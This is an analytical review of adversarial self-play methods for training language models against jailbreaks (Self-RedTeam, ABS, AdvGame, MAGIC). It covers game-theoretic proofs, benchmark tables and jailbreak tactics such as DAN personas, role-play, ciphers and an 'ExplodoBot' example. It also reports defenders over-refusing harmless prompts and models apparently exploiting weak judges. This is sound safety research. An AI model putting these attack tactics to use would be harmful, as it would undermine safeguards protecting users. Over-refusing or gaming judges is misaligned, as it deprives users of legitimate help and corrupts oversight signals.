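A defender can be safe at equilibrium but useless. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) constructs two equilibria of the simpler game, assuming that a refusal always earns exactly 0. In one, the defender refuses everything and the attacker sends only prompts on which no answer could earn more than 0. The defender has no reason to start answering, and the attacker cannot lower a refusing defender's reward below 0. In the other, an ideal defender gives the best possible answer to every prompt, and the attacker again sends only prompts on which the best answer earns 0.

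The defender's payoff is 0 in both equilibria, because all Nash equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, although La Malfa and colleagues describe the two as the lowest and highest extremes of that payoff. The two defenders differ only on harmless prompts, which neither attacker sends, so both receive the same reward during play.

Liu and colleagues have a good reply, because the reward they train on penalises refusing harmless prompts. Always refusing lowers the defender's reward by 2k on each one, and the seeds keep producing more of them. Under the reward table, a defender that refuses every harmful prompt and safely answers every harmless one earns h + k whatever the attacker sends. This is the maximum reward, so the value of the game is h + k. If another defender averaged less than that on any prompt, the attacker would switch to that prompt. So at every Nash equilibrium of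 this zero-sum part, the defender gives a correct answer to every prompt with certainty. This rules out both the always-refusing defender and the one that answers dangerously half the time.

The conclusion assumes that WildGuard's labels are right, that one network can represent the ideal defender and that no KL penalty pulls the model away from that ideal. It also applies only to global equilibria. After training without hidden reasoning, a Llama-3.1-8B model answered 53% of harmless prompts written to look like attacks, down from 98% before training. With hidden reasoning it answered 85%, and with both hidden reasoning and SFT it answered 94%. All these runs included the penalty for refusing, so the penalty alone was not enough to prevent heavy over-refusal.

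### Benchmarks and training curves

The main comparison is with a defender-only run, in which the same model trains on a fixed set of prompts. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on the adversarial parts of four benchmarks. DAN is a collection of prompts that tell the model to adopt an unrestricted persona.

| Model and training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
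| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 30.3 | 86.4 | 39.0 | 27.8 |
| Defender-only | 17.4 | 59.4 | 12.4 | 13.2 |
| Self-play | 8.3 | 31.8 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| Defender-only + SFT | 20.2 | 56.6 | 21.4 | 15.9 |
| Self-play + SFT | 17.9 | 48.9 | 22.2 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 23.7 | 67.5 | 54.0 | 25.9 |
| Defender-only | 11.1 | 34.5 | 19.7 | 13.9 |
| Self-play | 3.5 | 14.0 | 24.6 | 10.9 |
| Defender-only + SFT | 10.2 | 25.9 | 23.0 | 13.7 |
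| Self-play + SFT | 9.4 | 21.4 | 23.9 | 14.4 |

Without SFT, self-play did better in seven of the eight comparisons, often by a wide margin. With SFT, which Liu and colleagues present as their main method, the advantage shrank on the first two benchmarks and disappeared on DAN and HarmBench. It held up best on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training seeds.

Liu and colleagues report that self-play beats defender-only training on adversarial prompts for all their models. On the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, the two methods reduced instruction-following by similar amounts. The model followed all the instructions in 80% of test prompts before training, 69% after either method, and about 74–75% when training included SFT.

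The comparison does not isolate the effect of training against an opponent that adapts. Self-play adds 50% more training samples. The seeds are requests without jailbreak wrapping, so the defender-only run also appears to lack the disguised prompts that the attacker writes. A third run, with a frozen attacker rewriting the same number of seeds, would show how much of the gain comes from the disguised prompts alone.

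The evidence on attack diversity is more direct, because the baseline is an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each method into 35 known tactics. The attacker with a fixed opponent used one tactic, embedding the request in a detailed narrative, in 86% of its attacks. The self-play attacker used no single tactic in more than 30% of its attacks. Measured by entropy, the fixed-opponent attacker's distribution is as diverse as 1.9 equally common tactics, and the self-play attacker's is as diverse as 4.6.

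The two-style game predicts such a difference. An attacker can always do best with a single style against a fixed defender, but a defender that responds makes any single style stop working. The spread of tactics is therefore good evidence that the defender was responding. It is weaker evidence of an equilibrium, which also requires that the defender can't do better against the attacker's mix of styles by changing its strategy.

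The training curves are weak evidence of convergence. The defender loses at first but ends with a harmlessness rate near 100% against its own attacker, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that training has moved towards the safe region their theorem describes. But the defender-only runs reached near-perfect harmlessness even faster on their fixed prompts, and did worse on most benchmarks. The learning rate also fell to about a third of its initial value by the end of training at step 200, which flattens any curve. The plotted lines are averages over eight runs, so cycles that were out of step between runs would largely cancel.

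Under Theorem 1, a defender at a Nash equilibrium is safe on every prompt, so a single unsafe answer shows that the pair has not reached one. The Qwen2.5-7B defender failed on 32% of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts after self-play, and on 49% with SFT. These prompts are disguised versions of harmful requests, which the attacker is instructed to write. Some failures might occur even at an equilibrium of the game actually trained, because of the KL penalty or the network's limited capacity. The results show that the defender became safer but the pair did not converge to the equilibrium in the theorem.

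### When the two gradients cancel

Sharing weights can also stop training at points where neither player has finished learning. This follows from the published update, leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and the bonus terms. Suppose the attacker acts from parameters a and the defender from parameters d. The defender's gradient is ∂V/∂d, and the attacker, which wants V to fall, contributes −∂V/∂a. With a single parameter vector θ, a and d are both equal to θ, and the combined step is proportional to

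∂V/∂d − ∂V/∂a.

This is zero whenever the two derivatives are equal, even if neither is zero. A simple example is V = a + d. Both derivatives are 1, so a shared parameter never moves from its starting value. Separate players would move forever, with the defender raising d and the attacker lowering a.

Adding curvature gives the game an equilibrium that a shared parameter still misses:

V(a, d) = a + d + a²/2 − d²/2.

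With separate parameters, the only Nash equilibrium is a = −1, d = 1, and its value is 0. With a shared parameter, the combined step is (1 − θ) − (1 + θ) = −2θ, so training converges to θ = 0, halfway between the equilibrium values of a and d. The defender's measured payoff there is also 0, so it can't be used to detect that training missed the equilibrium. But after release, an attacker can lower the payoff to −½ by moving to a = −1, while the equilibrium defender would still get 0 against that attacker.

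With shared parameters, the relative weight of the two roles changes where their gradients cancel, whereas between separate players it only sets the timescale ratio and leaves the stationary points in place. If the attacker's part counts half as much in the example, training stops at θ = ⅓ instead of 0. In Self-RedTeam, dividing each role's rewards by their own standard deviation can shift the stopping point in the same way. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes another system with one shared model, in which a judge's score from 1 to 5 gives the two roles complementary rewards and a coefficient λ controls their relative weight. There, too, λ can affect where training ends as well as how fast it gets there.

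La Malfa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a less rigorous argument. They define the two objectives as exact opposites in the shared weights, so their full gradients would sum to zero everywhere. Their formula for the combined update is correct only if each role's gradient passes through that role's own text, as it does in training. They also argue that a successful defence makes the model less likely to write the prompt that failed, which steers it away from finding stronger attacks. But a separate attacker would also become less likely to write failed prompts. Sharing weights matters because both roles' updates change the same weights, so learning to refuse may interfere with learning to attack.

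This matters to the extent that the two roles rely on the same weights. The model receives a different instruction in each role, so it can learn to behave differently in each. In an extreme case, the attacker's behaviour depends only on a weight θ₁ and the defender's only on θ₂. If V = θ₁ + θ₂, the combined step lowers θ₁ and raises θ₂, as two separate players would. Even so, counting conditions gives some reason for concern. In a model with n weights, cancellation imposes n conditions, while an equilibrium imposes 2n conditions on the same weights because both gradients must vanish. This count proves little, because large networks have so much spare capacity, but it suggests that points of cancellation are easier to find than equilibria.

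There is some evidence that the two roles interfere with each other in practice. Liu and colleagues found that the attacker sometimes refused to write an attack. A judge model classed 25% of sampled outputs from the Llama-3.1-8B attacker as refusals, and 7% for a version of Llama whose refusal behaviour had been removed before training. The rate was about 0.1% or less in Qwen models of three sizes. Liu and colleagues attribute the refusals to Llama's existing tendency to refuse, not to their framework. The Qwen results show that one set of weights can play both roles with almost no attacker refusals, but they do not rule out a subtler loss in which the attacker complies and writes weaker prompts.

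*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) measures the conflict directly by comparing the directions of the attacker's and defender's gradients on the same episodes in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model. The gradients pointed in opposing directions for the shared weights, but showed no systematic opposition when each role had its own set of weights. The measurements come from one checkpoint, and opposing gradients can slow training without stopping it, so the results support the argument's premise more than its conclusion.

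### Separate adapters on a frozen model

La Malfa and colleagues propose Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), which freezes the original model and trains a small adapter for each role. The adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two much thinner matrices to each large weight matrix and trains only the thin ones. For Qwen2.5-14B, the larger LoRA setting adds about 250 million parameters, or 2% of the model. The rewards, prompts and judge are the same as in Self-RedTeam. Updating one adapter leaves the other unchanged, so the two roles' gradients can no longer cancel.

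La Malfa and colleagues tested both kinds of attacker alone by running them against the untrained base model, using 100 harmful requests and GPT-5.4 as judge. They also ran a cross-play tournament in which each method's attacker faced the other method's defender.

| Attacker | Against the base model, 3B | Against the base model, 7B | Against the other method's defender, 3B | Against the other method's defender, 7B |
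|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 18% | 9% | 6% | 6% |
| ABS | 35% | 24% | 17% | 18% |

The results against the base model show that the ABS attackers were stronger. At 3B, this is partly because the Self-RedTeam attacker often produced instructions such as "make the prompt more detailed" instead of an actual attack, according to GPT-5.4's analysis of the transcripts. La Malfa and colleagues interpret the cross-play results as showing that the shared-model defender is much more permissive. But attacker and defender both change between the two rows, so a stronger attacker could explain the gap even if the defenders were equally permissive. Each cell also has only 100 requests, so a rate near 17% has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points.

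On fixed benchmarks, ABS did clearly better than Self-RedTeam at 3B, and the two were close at 7B. At 14B the results were mixed (attack success in per cent):

| Qwen2.5-14B | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.6 | 84.5 | 64.7 | 11.9 |
| Self-RedTeam | 11.6 | 66.1 | 46.7 | 5.6 |
| ABS, step 100 | 11.9 | 77.9 | 48.7 | 8.4 |
| ABS, step 125 | 13.1 | 70.6 | 44.6 | 9.3 |

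Self-RedTeam has the lower rate on three of the four benchmarks. Between steps 100 and 125, the ABS defender improved on two benchmarks and got worse on the other two, so it had not settled when training stopped.

The Self-RedTeam models in this comparison also scored much worse than the ones Liu and colleagues describe. On WildJailbreak, La Malfa and colleagues measured 73% attack success for the 7B model, while the original paper reported 32%, or 49% with SFT. Their figure for the untrained model was only 3 points higher than the original paper's, so a harsher evaluation overall is unlikely to explain the gap. A different checkpoint or prompt template might explain it. The 7B ABS model's 76% is well above both of the original Self-RedTeam figures.

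Even a clear win for ABS would not show that sharing weights was the problem, because ABS also replaces full fine-tuning with LoRA and changes the learning rates. The missing control is a single LoRA adapter trained in both roles.

Training with separate adapters was also unstable. A 7B run with the larger adapter was improving at step 50, with 22% attack success on WildGuardTest. By step 100, attack success was 81% on WildGuardTest and 100% on WildJailbreak and DAN, while compliance with harmless prompts had fallen from 90% to 3%. La Malfa and colleagues report that collapsed models typically produce long rows of exclamation marks, so the 100% rates probably reflect how the classifier scores nonsense rather than harmful help from the model.

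Separation also brings back the ordinary two-player dynamics, in which learning speeds matter. La Malfa and colleagues set the attacker's learning rate to 1 × 10⁻⁶ and the defender's to 3 × 10⁻⁶, a nominal timescale ratio τ of ⅓. In the second quadratic game, training could settle where the attacker was weakest whenever the ratio was below 2. The threshold for two adapters is unknown, but a defender that learns three times as fast as its attacker risks the same outcome.

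## AdvGame: separate models with different goals

AdvGame gives the attacker and the defender separate weights, so their gradients cannot cancel as they can in Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues, most of them at Meta, released it in December 2025 and published it at ICML 2026. They argue that a single shared model would be unsafe as a defender because the right instruction could make it write harmful attacks. They also make the game general-sum.

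### One training step

In the main experiments both models start as Qwen2.5-7B. As in Self-RedTeam, the seeds are harmful and harmless requests from WildJailbreak. For each seed, training proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker writes two prompts that rephrase the seed.
2. A judge checks whether each prompt is faithful to the seed's intent.
3. The defender writes two answers to each faithful prompt, seeing only the prompt.
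4. A judge picks the better of the two answers to each prompt.
5. A judge compares the two prompts by looking at the winning answer to each, and picks the prompt that served the attacker better.
6. Both models take a DPO step at the same time.

One larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, does all the judging. When it compares answers, it sees the seed but not the attacker's prompt, which leaves the attacker fewer ways to manipulate the judge. The defender should comply with a harmless seed and deflect a harmful one by offering safe information on a related subject. For harmful seeds, the judge's instructions assign a good deflection 8 to 10 points out of 10, a flat refusal 3 to 5, and a compliant or unreadable answer at most 2.

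The attacker wins on a harmful seed if the defender complies and on a harmless seed if the defender deflects, so it learns to make the defender mistake one type of request for the other. An unfaithful prompt always loses to a faithful one.

Because step 5 uses the winning answers, the attacker trains against a slightly better defender than the current one. If the defender deflects 70% of the time, the better of two answers is a deflection 91% of the time. Paulus and colleagues took this idea from optimistic methods for finding equilibria and report that it made the final defender slightly better.

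### Gibberish as a winning move

A zero-sum attacker would receive the negative of the defender's score. The table shows this for a harmful seed, with scores chosen to fit the judge's instructions.

| Defender's answer | Defender's score (deflection) | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker (compliance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good deflection | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Harmful instructions | 0 | 0 | 9 |
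| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero-sum attacker gets the same reward whether the defender produces gibberish or harmful instructions, and confusing a 7-billion-parameter model may be much easier than persuading it. With swapped goals, the attacker gets no reward for gibberish.

This objection is more about the path of training than the equilibrium. A defender at an exact zero-sum equilibrium would resist confusion as well as persuasion. Paulus and colleagues expect that training would not get close to this equilibrium, because the attacker would learn to confuse the defender, which is easier than persuading it. The argument is plausible, but their ablations don't include a zero-sum version of AdvGame to test it.

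The swapped rewards remain close to zero-sum. A good deflection and a harmful answer both give the two players 9 points in total, so between those two outcomes one side's gain is the other's loss. Refusals and gibberish are exceptions because the defender loses points that the attacker doesn't receive. As with the ambiguous prompt, a defender that commits first might exploit this, such as by refusing one kind of prompt until the attacker stops using it. The AdvGame updates don't search for such commitments because each model follows only its own gradient.

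### The argument for a unique equilibrium

Paulus and colleagues derive their unique Nash equilibrium for lookup-table policies, with both models paying a KL penalty of weight β. With such policies, the attacker determines how often each prompt arrives but not which answers to it are best. For prompt p and answer r, the defender's optimum is

d*(r | p) ∝ d_ref(r | p) × exp(R(p, r)/β),

where R is the defender's reward. This is the only maximum because the penalised reward is strictly concave in the answer probabilities.

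Once d* is fixed, every prompt has a definite value V(p) to the attacker, namely its average reward over the answers that d* gives. The attacker faces the same kind of problem, and its optimum for seed s is

a*(p | s) ∝ a_ref(p | s) × exp(V(p)/β).

The pair (a*, d*) is therefore the unique equilibrium. The attacker's penalty makes a* give some probability to every prompt that its reference model could write, so d* must respond optimally to all of them. The equilibrium is thus subgame-perfect over those prompts.

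If the models behaved like lookup tables, nothing would make training circle either. Near the equilibrium, a small change in the attacker would not change the defender's gradient, so the defender would settle by itself and the attacker afterwards. This would happen at any timescale ratio τ, provided the steps were small enough.

How strongly training favours safe answers depends on how the judge's choices translate into rewards. AdvGame uses β = 0.1. If a judge prefers a safe answer to a harmful one 90% of the time, the reward difference under the Bradley-Terry model behind DPO is ln 9, and the optimal defender multiplies the odds of the safe answer by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. A second version of AdvGame uses identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the probability of winning the comparison. Because that probability cannot exceed 1, the optimal defender multiplies the odds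 by only e⁴, or about 55, with the same judge. If the reference model answers harmfully 20% of the time, the optimal defender still does so about 0.5% of the time under IPO, but almost never under DPO.

### One network and a hidden type of request

A network cannot choose its answer to each prompt separately. Suppose one weight z controls the defender's behaviour on two prompts, with loss (z − 1)² on prompt A and (z + 1)² on prompt B. With a separate weight for each prompt, the defender would choose 1 for A and −1 for B and have zero loss on both. With a shared weight, its best choice depends on the attacker. It is z = 2q − 1, where q is the share of attacks that use A. If q is 90%, the defender picks z = 0.8 and its loss is 0.04 on A but 3.24 on B, so the attacker gains by switching to B.

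This small game still has a unique equilibrium, at z = 0 and q = ½, because the loss is convex in z. A game over the weights of a language model is not guaranteed to have a unique equilibrium.

The argument also requires the defender to know the original seed and whether it was harmful. The reward depends on both, as does the equilibrium defender in the proof, but the actual defender sees only the attacker's prompt. In an appendix, Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that optimal behaviour requires knowledge of the original seed, but they don't work out what follows for a defender without it.

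The attacker can greatly change which answer is best for the defender, even if the defender has complete freedom on every prompt. Suppose that harmful and harmless seeds are equally common and that the attacker can turn either kind into the same ambiguous prompt, so it controls what share of the ambiguous prompts come from harmful seeds. The reference defender deflects this prompt half the time, and the judge always prefers deflection for a harmful seed and compliance for a harmless one. If the share is 60%, the judge prefers deflection 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the defender's best odds of deflecting are then 1.5¹⁰ to 1, so it deflects 98% of the time. If the share is 40%, it deflects 2% of the time.

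If the defender mostly deflects, the attacker gains by using the ambiguous prompt more for harmless seeds, which lowers the share of ambiguous prompts that come from harmful seeds and makes complying the better response. If the defender mostly complies, the attacker does the reverse. The only equilibrium is for the defender to deflect half the time. If the attacker's only alternative is a prompt that reveals the seed's type, and its reference model uses the two prompts equally often, then at equilibrium the attacker turns nearly every seed into the ambiguous prompt and the defender is wrong half the time. A defender that could see the type of request would almost never be wrong.

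The faithfulness rule limits this problem but doesn't remove it. A prompt written from a harmful seed must be one whose answer would also answer the seed. A question about which cleaning products release poisonous gas can meet that condition and also be a faithful version of a harmless question about home safety. How often the trained attacker finds such prompts has to be measured.

### Results and ablations

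The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, on adversarial prompts, with GPT-4o judging whether the answers were harmful. The last column shows how often the model answered harmless WildJailbreak requests written to look like attacks. AdvGame-DPO and AdvGame-IPO take their training samples from moving averages of the two models' weights.

| Model and training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered |
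|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 38.6 | 100.0 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| AdvGame-DPO | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 94.4 |
| AdvGame-IPO | 4.7 | 7.8 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 91.6 |
| AdvGame-GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 | 8.0 | 93.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 25.0 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 29.7 | 98.8 |
| Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 9.8 | 72.8 |
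| AdvGame-DPO | 7.4 | 6.4 | 42.0 | 2.1 | 69.9 |
| AdvGame-IPO | 9.6 | 6.3 | 43.3 | 1.5 | 78.8 |
| AdvGame-GRPO | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 45.6 |

On Qwen, AdvGame-DPO is far safer than Self-RedTeam and answers only slightly fewer harmless requests. The Self-RedTeam figure on WildJailbreak lies between the results Liu and colleagues reported with and without SFT, so the baseline looks fair. AdvGame changes the weights, rewards, judge and training algorithm together, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters.

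The KL penalty is unlikely to explain the remaining failures under DPO. The optimum shifts the odds by a factor in the billions, which would make even a reference model that complied 99% of the time safe. More likely causes are prompts that training never covered, conflicts between prompts that share weights, or errors by the judge.

Paulus and colleagues tested how much the attacker matters by rewarding it only for producing the right format, not for jailbreaking. The defender's general abilities were about the same as with an attacker rewarded for jailbreaking, but attacks on it succeeded more often. If the defender could optimise its response to every prompt separately and saw each prompt often enough, the attacker wouldn't affect where the defender ended up. The result suggests that the choice of prompts matters in practice, whether because the defender's weights are shared across prompts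 or because the weak attacker rarely writes the relevant ones. It doesn't show that the attacker must keep adapting, because a strong attacker that was trained beforehand and then frozen might do as well, and Paulus and colleagues didn't test one.

A point-wise judge, which scores each answer alone, raised the reward curves of both players but produced a defender that was less safe and less capable. The two runs used different judges to compute the plotted rewards, so the curves are not directly comparable. A 7-billion-parameter judge had a similar effect and gave higher rewards than the 32-billion-parameter judge. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the models learned to exploit the weaker judges' mistakes.

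GRPO gave the least stable training. On Qwen, its rewards fluctuated strongly and the defender's reward on validation prompts declined. On Llama, GRPO produced the lowest attack success in the table, but the model answered fewer than half of the harmless requests, and its score on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, fell from 33.6 to 20.7. Paulus and colleagues say that better settings or rewards might help. Bullwinkel and colleagues had stable GRPO runs using several separately normalised rewards and an attacker trained in advance.

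Smaller differences between variants are also uncertain, because AdvGame's tables give one figure per variant without a spread across random seeds. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained each variant of their own system three times, the standard deviation on WildJailbreak ranged from 5 to 17 percentage points. The 14-point gap between DPO and GRPO on Qwen could therefore be partly due to chance.

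### The moving average

The moving average of the weights has the largest effect in the ablations. In AdvGame-DPO, slowly changing copies of the attacker and the defender write all the prompts and answers used in training. The main models learn from these samples, and the copies then move a little towards the main models. At the end, the developer keeps the copies. When the main models wrote the samples themselves, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 49.5%. Ordinary variation between seeds can't explain a gap this large.

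For GRPO the effect went the other way, as the WildJailbreak results on Qwen show:

| Training method | Samples from the current models | Samples from the moving averages |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairwise judge | 49.5% | 8.5% |
| GRPO, point-wise judge | 22.3% | 55.6% |

GRPO performed better when the current models wrote the samples. The instability is therefore not specific to GRPO, and the main comparison between the methods also reflects the judge and the source of the samples.

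In the two-style game, the average strategy over a long run approached equilibrium while the players kept circling. It is tempting to explain the DPO result in the same way, but AdvGame's average is too short. Paulus and colleagues call 0.95 the decay rate, which suggests that the average keeps 95% of its old value at each step and so covers roughly the last 20 steps. (Their printed formula puts the 95% on the newest weights, but such an average would barely differ from the current model.)

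*The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training* (Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues, 2018) analysed this kind of average for the harm function xy. Unlike a uniform average over the whole run, a moving average with a fixed decay rate keeps circling, but on a smaller loop. With a decay rate of 0.95, a cycle of 63 steps keeps 46% of its width, and a cycle of 600 steps keeps 98%. Random errors that are independent from step to step shrink to 16% of their size. An average with this decay rate therefore removes noise much better than slow cycles, and AdvGame's batch size of 4 produces plenty of noise.

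Yazıcı and colleagues also kept their average outside the training loop, so it could not affect the game. They proved that near a local Nash equilibrium, the averaged weights converge if and only if the underlying training does. AdvGame's average is inside the loop, so each model learns against an older version of its opponent. In the two-style game, this makes the circling worse because each player responds to a strategy the other no longer uses. With simultaneous updates, η = 0.1 and a decay rate of 0.95, the distance from equilibrium grows by about 2.9% per step, compared with 0.5% without averaging.

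Paulus and colleagues derive the average from a different theory, the one behind Nash-MD. This earlier algorithm, by their co-author Rémi Munos and others, trains a model against a mixture of itself and the reference model. For lookup-table policies, its last iterate provably converges to the equilibrium of a game in which two models compete to write the preferred answer. Sampling from the exact mixture takes too much computation for large language models, so AdvGame uses the moving average instead. This average starts at the reference model but retains only 0.6% of it after 100 steps, so it soon stops keeping training close to the reference model. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker and a defender that learn against each other's current averages.

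Sampling may explain the GRPO result. GRPO estimates how the current model's reward would change, and samples from an older copy distort that estimate. DPO compares two given answers, and if the model is flexible enough, the optimum is the same regardless of their source, provided that both kinds of answer keep appearing. DPO can therefore benefit from steadier data without the same distortion. Paulus and colleagues suggest that training on current samples overfits to recent changes and that the average smooths them out.

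On this evidence, steadier sampling is a better explanation than convergence of a time average, but the ablation is not conclusive. To help separate the two, the developer could train with samples from the current models and average the weights only for evaluation. If the averaged model turned out to be as safe as the AdvGame defender, the current models would probably have been fluctuating around a good point. Testing several checkpoints from the same run would also show whether 49.5% was typical or came from stopping at a bad moment.

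### The meaning of "converges"

In the ICML abstract, Paulus and colleagues write that the attacker "converges into a strong, general-purpose red-teaming agent". With ten attempts per goal, it succeeded on 56% of HarmBench goals against the untrained Qwen model and on 11% against its own defender. These rates show that the attacker is effective, but not that it had stopped changing or that it could not do better against this defender. A gradient-based search for unreadable suffixes succeeded on 25% of goals against the same defender.

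Based on the learning curves in Appendix C, "converges" can mean only that average rewards became steady within the budget of 48 hours or 1,000 steps. The curves plot each player's average reward on a scale from −1 to 10 and include validation on 256 harmful and 256 harmless adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak. The DPO and IPO curves are similar and fairly steady, while the GRPO curves swing widely. The DPO and IPO updates don't use these rewards, which the trainer computes only to monitor the run.

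Rewards can be steady at a spurious point, so the reward curves alone cannot show whether training reached a good equilibrium or the defender only learned to beat a weak attacker. Paulus and colleagues report a single learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and update both models simultaneously, so the nominal learning-rate ratio τ is 1. In the second quadratic game, training at that ratio settled where the attacker was at its weakest. The effective ratio in AdvGame is unknown, however, because it also depends on Adam-style scaling, the KL penalties and the different numbers of samples.

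The Llama runs give more direct evidence that the pair did not reach a Nash equilibrium. The defender complied with harmless requests more often on training prompts than on validation prompts, which Paulus and colleagues attribute to the Llama attacker covering too few kinds of prompt. An attacker that wrote more harmless requests in the style of the validation set would make the defender deflect more often and earn a higher reward. Unless the KL penalty on such prompts outweighed that gain, the attacker was not playing a best response, as a Nash equilibrium requires. The DAN results suggest that the attacker also covered too few kinds of harmful request. These persona prompts still worked against the Llama defender 42% of the time after training, compared with 49% before, while three other defences that Paulus and colleagues tested on a closely related Llama model held them to 1% or less.

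## MAGIC: training in rounds and the question of who leads

AdvGame updates both models at every step. MAGIC, which Wen and colleagues released in February 2026 and presented at ICML the same year, trains one model at a time while the other stays frozen. It aims for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender would be safe even on prompts that the attacker never writes.

### A supervised start, then alternating blocks

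A safety-trained model makes a poor attacker because it often refuses to rewrite harmful requests, so Wen and colleagues first fine-tune the attacker on examples. They start from SorryBench, a public collection of 440 unsafe requests, each rewritten in 20 ways such as role-play, Morse code or an appeal to authority. Gemini 2.5 Pro adds the reasoning that leads from each request to its rewrite. The training set also includes 20,000 harmless requests that another model reworded to look suspicious.

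Reinforcement learning then uses 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless seeds from WildJailbreak, in alternating blocks of 15 steps:

1. In a defender block, the frozen attacker writes one prompt per seed. The defender samples four answers to each prompt and takes a GRPO step.
2. In an attacker block, the attacker writes four prompts per seed and the frozen defender answers each one. The attacker then takes a GRPO step.

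Training is scheduled for 300 steps but stops early, at step 200. If the step count includes both players' steps, the defender gets seven blocks before training stops.

The rewards follow the same pattern as in Self-RedTeam, with the model Qwen3Guard as the judge. The defender gains 1 for a safe answer and loses 1 for an unsafe or borderline one. It also gains or loses 0.5 depending on whether it was right to refuse or answer, given the seed. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's total, plus or minus 0.5 for its format. The KL penalty has weight zero, so it cannot prevent the equilibrium from being completely safe.

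The attacker's instructions require it to preserve the seed's meaning, but the reward formulas contain no term for this. If the attacker turned every seed into the same harmless question, the defender would average 1.0 whether it refused or answered, compared with 1.5 for a correct response to every seed. The attacker would gain 0.5 without causing any harm.

### Theorem 3.2 and its proof

A pair of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in MAGIC if it meets two conditions:

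1. For every possible prompt, the defender's answers earn the highest average reward available on that prompt.
2. The attacker's prompts earn it the most against that defender.

Theorem 3.2 assumes that every prompt has a safe fallback, such as a refusal, with a reward of at least 0. It concludes that every answer the equilibrium defender might give also earns at least 0, which is the paper's definition of safe. The definition fits the rewards above, because unsafe answers earn −0.5 or −1.5 and safe ones at least 0.5. The proof takes any one prompt:

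1. Let M be the highest reward that any answer to it can earn. The fallback guarantees that M is at least 0.
2. Always giving the best answer earns M, and no mixture of answers can average more. A defender that meets condition 1 therefore averages exactly M.
3. If it ever gave an answer worth less than M, its average would fall below M.
4. So every answer it gives earns M, which is at least 0.

Wen and colleagues point out that this covers each sampled answer, while the Nash guarantee in Self-RedTeam's Theorem 1 covers only the average. The stronger conclusion comes from a stronger assumption. The Nash argument relies on an attacker that could switch prompts, whereas condition 1 requires the defender to give the best answer to every prompt, and the proof doesn't involve the attacker. A defender trained without any opponent would be just as safe if it met that condition. The theorem therefore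 gives no reason to expect that training against an attacker will produce such a defender, though it does show why one would be desirable.

Strictly speaking, a prompt starts a subgame only if the defender's input includes everything that affects its reward. In MAGIC, as in AdvGame, the reward also depends on the type of seed, which is not in that input, so when the defender should refuse depends on the attacker. The safety conclusion still holds because an unsafe answer loses points whatever the seed.

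### Leading with a prompt and leading with a policy

The two conditions make the attacker the leader, as it is in a single exchange. A released model, however, commits before its attackers do. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) notes that followers usually observe one action drawn from the leader's mixed strategy, not the strategy itself. A defender likewise sees one prompt, not the attacker's distribution of prompts, whereas attackers can query a released model many times before deciding what to send.

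The order would not matter if the defender met condition 1. But in the table of two attack styles, a defender limited to one guard cannot meet this condition, so it has no subgame-perfect strategy.

MAGIC's attacker blocks use the frozen defender as a stand-in for the perfect responder. Suppose each block in the two-style table lasts long enough for a full best response:

| Block | Choice | Harm at the end of the block |
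|---|---|---|
| Defender | guards against role-play | 10% |
| Attacker | switches to ciphers | 70% |
| Defender | guards against ciphers | 10% |
| Attacker | switches to role-play | 50% |

The sequence then repeats. Harm is 10% after every defender block, which is the value of the game when the attacker leads, but if the model is released then, harm rises to 50% or 70% once attackers adapt to it. Real swings could be smaller, because blocks of 15 steps may leave each player far from a best response. Neither player is a Stackelberg leader here, because neither player's updates account for how the other will respond.

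*Machine vs Machine* (2017) studies attacks on classifiers. It calls a defender that knows the attack in advance "not very realistic" and uses that case as the lower bound on risk.

Who commits first does not change the value if the defender may draw a whole model at random. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues prove this in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) for classifiers whose inputs an attacker can shift by a limited distance. In their example, the attacker can make either of two classifiers wrong on every input. If the defender picks one by coin flip, the error rate falls to 75%. An attacker that commits first can force the same error rate against these two classifiers by randomising its shifts. A single language model may be unable to reproduce such a mixture, even though it samples its answers.

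*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, July 2025) makes the defender the leader, but only for one reply at a time. The defender commits to a reply, and the attacker reads it before writing the next prompt. In the paper's example, the attacker tells the model to play a character called ExplodoBot. Redirecting the attacker to a safer tip looks harmless, but it lets the attacker ask next how ExplodoBot would explain smoke. A defender that looked ahead would refuse the first request.

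Han and Zhu's method trains no weights. It simulates follow-up prompts during a conversation and blocks any new prompt that closely resembles one that caused a jailbreak, either in the conversation or in simulation. Over 200 queries to DeepSeek-V3, it reduced the number of successful jailbreaks from 79 to 39 for the stronger of two search attacks. They call it a local equilibrium when prompts near the current one have a low average success rate. This is weaker than a Nash condition, because an attacker would choose the best nearby prompt, and one may work even if most fail.

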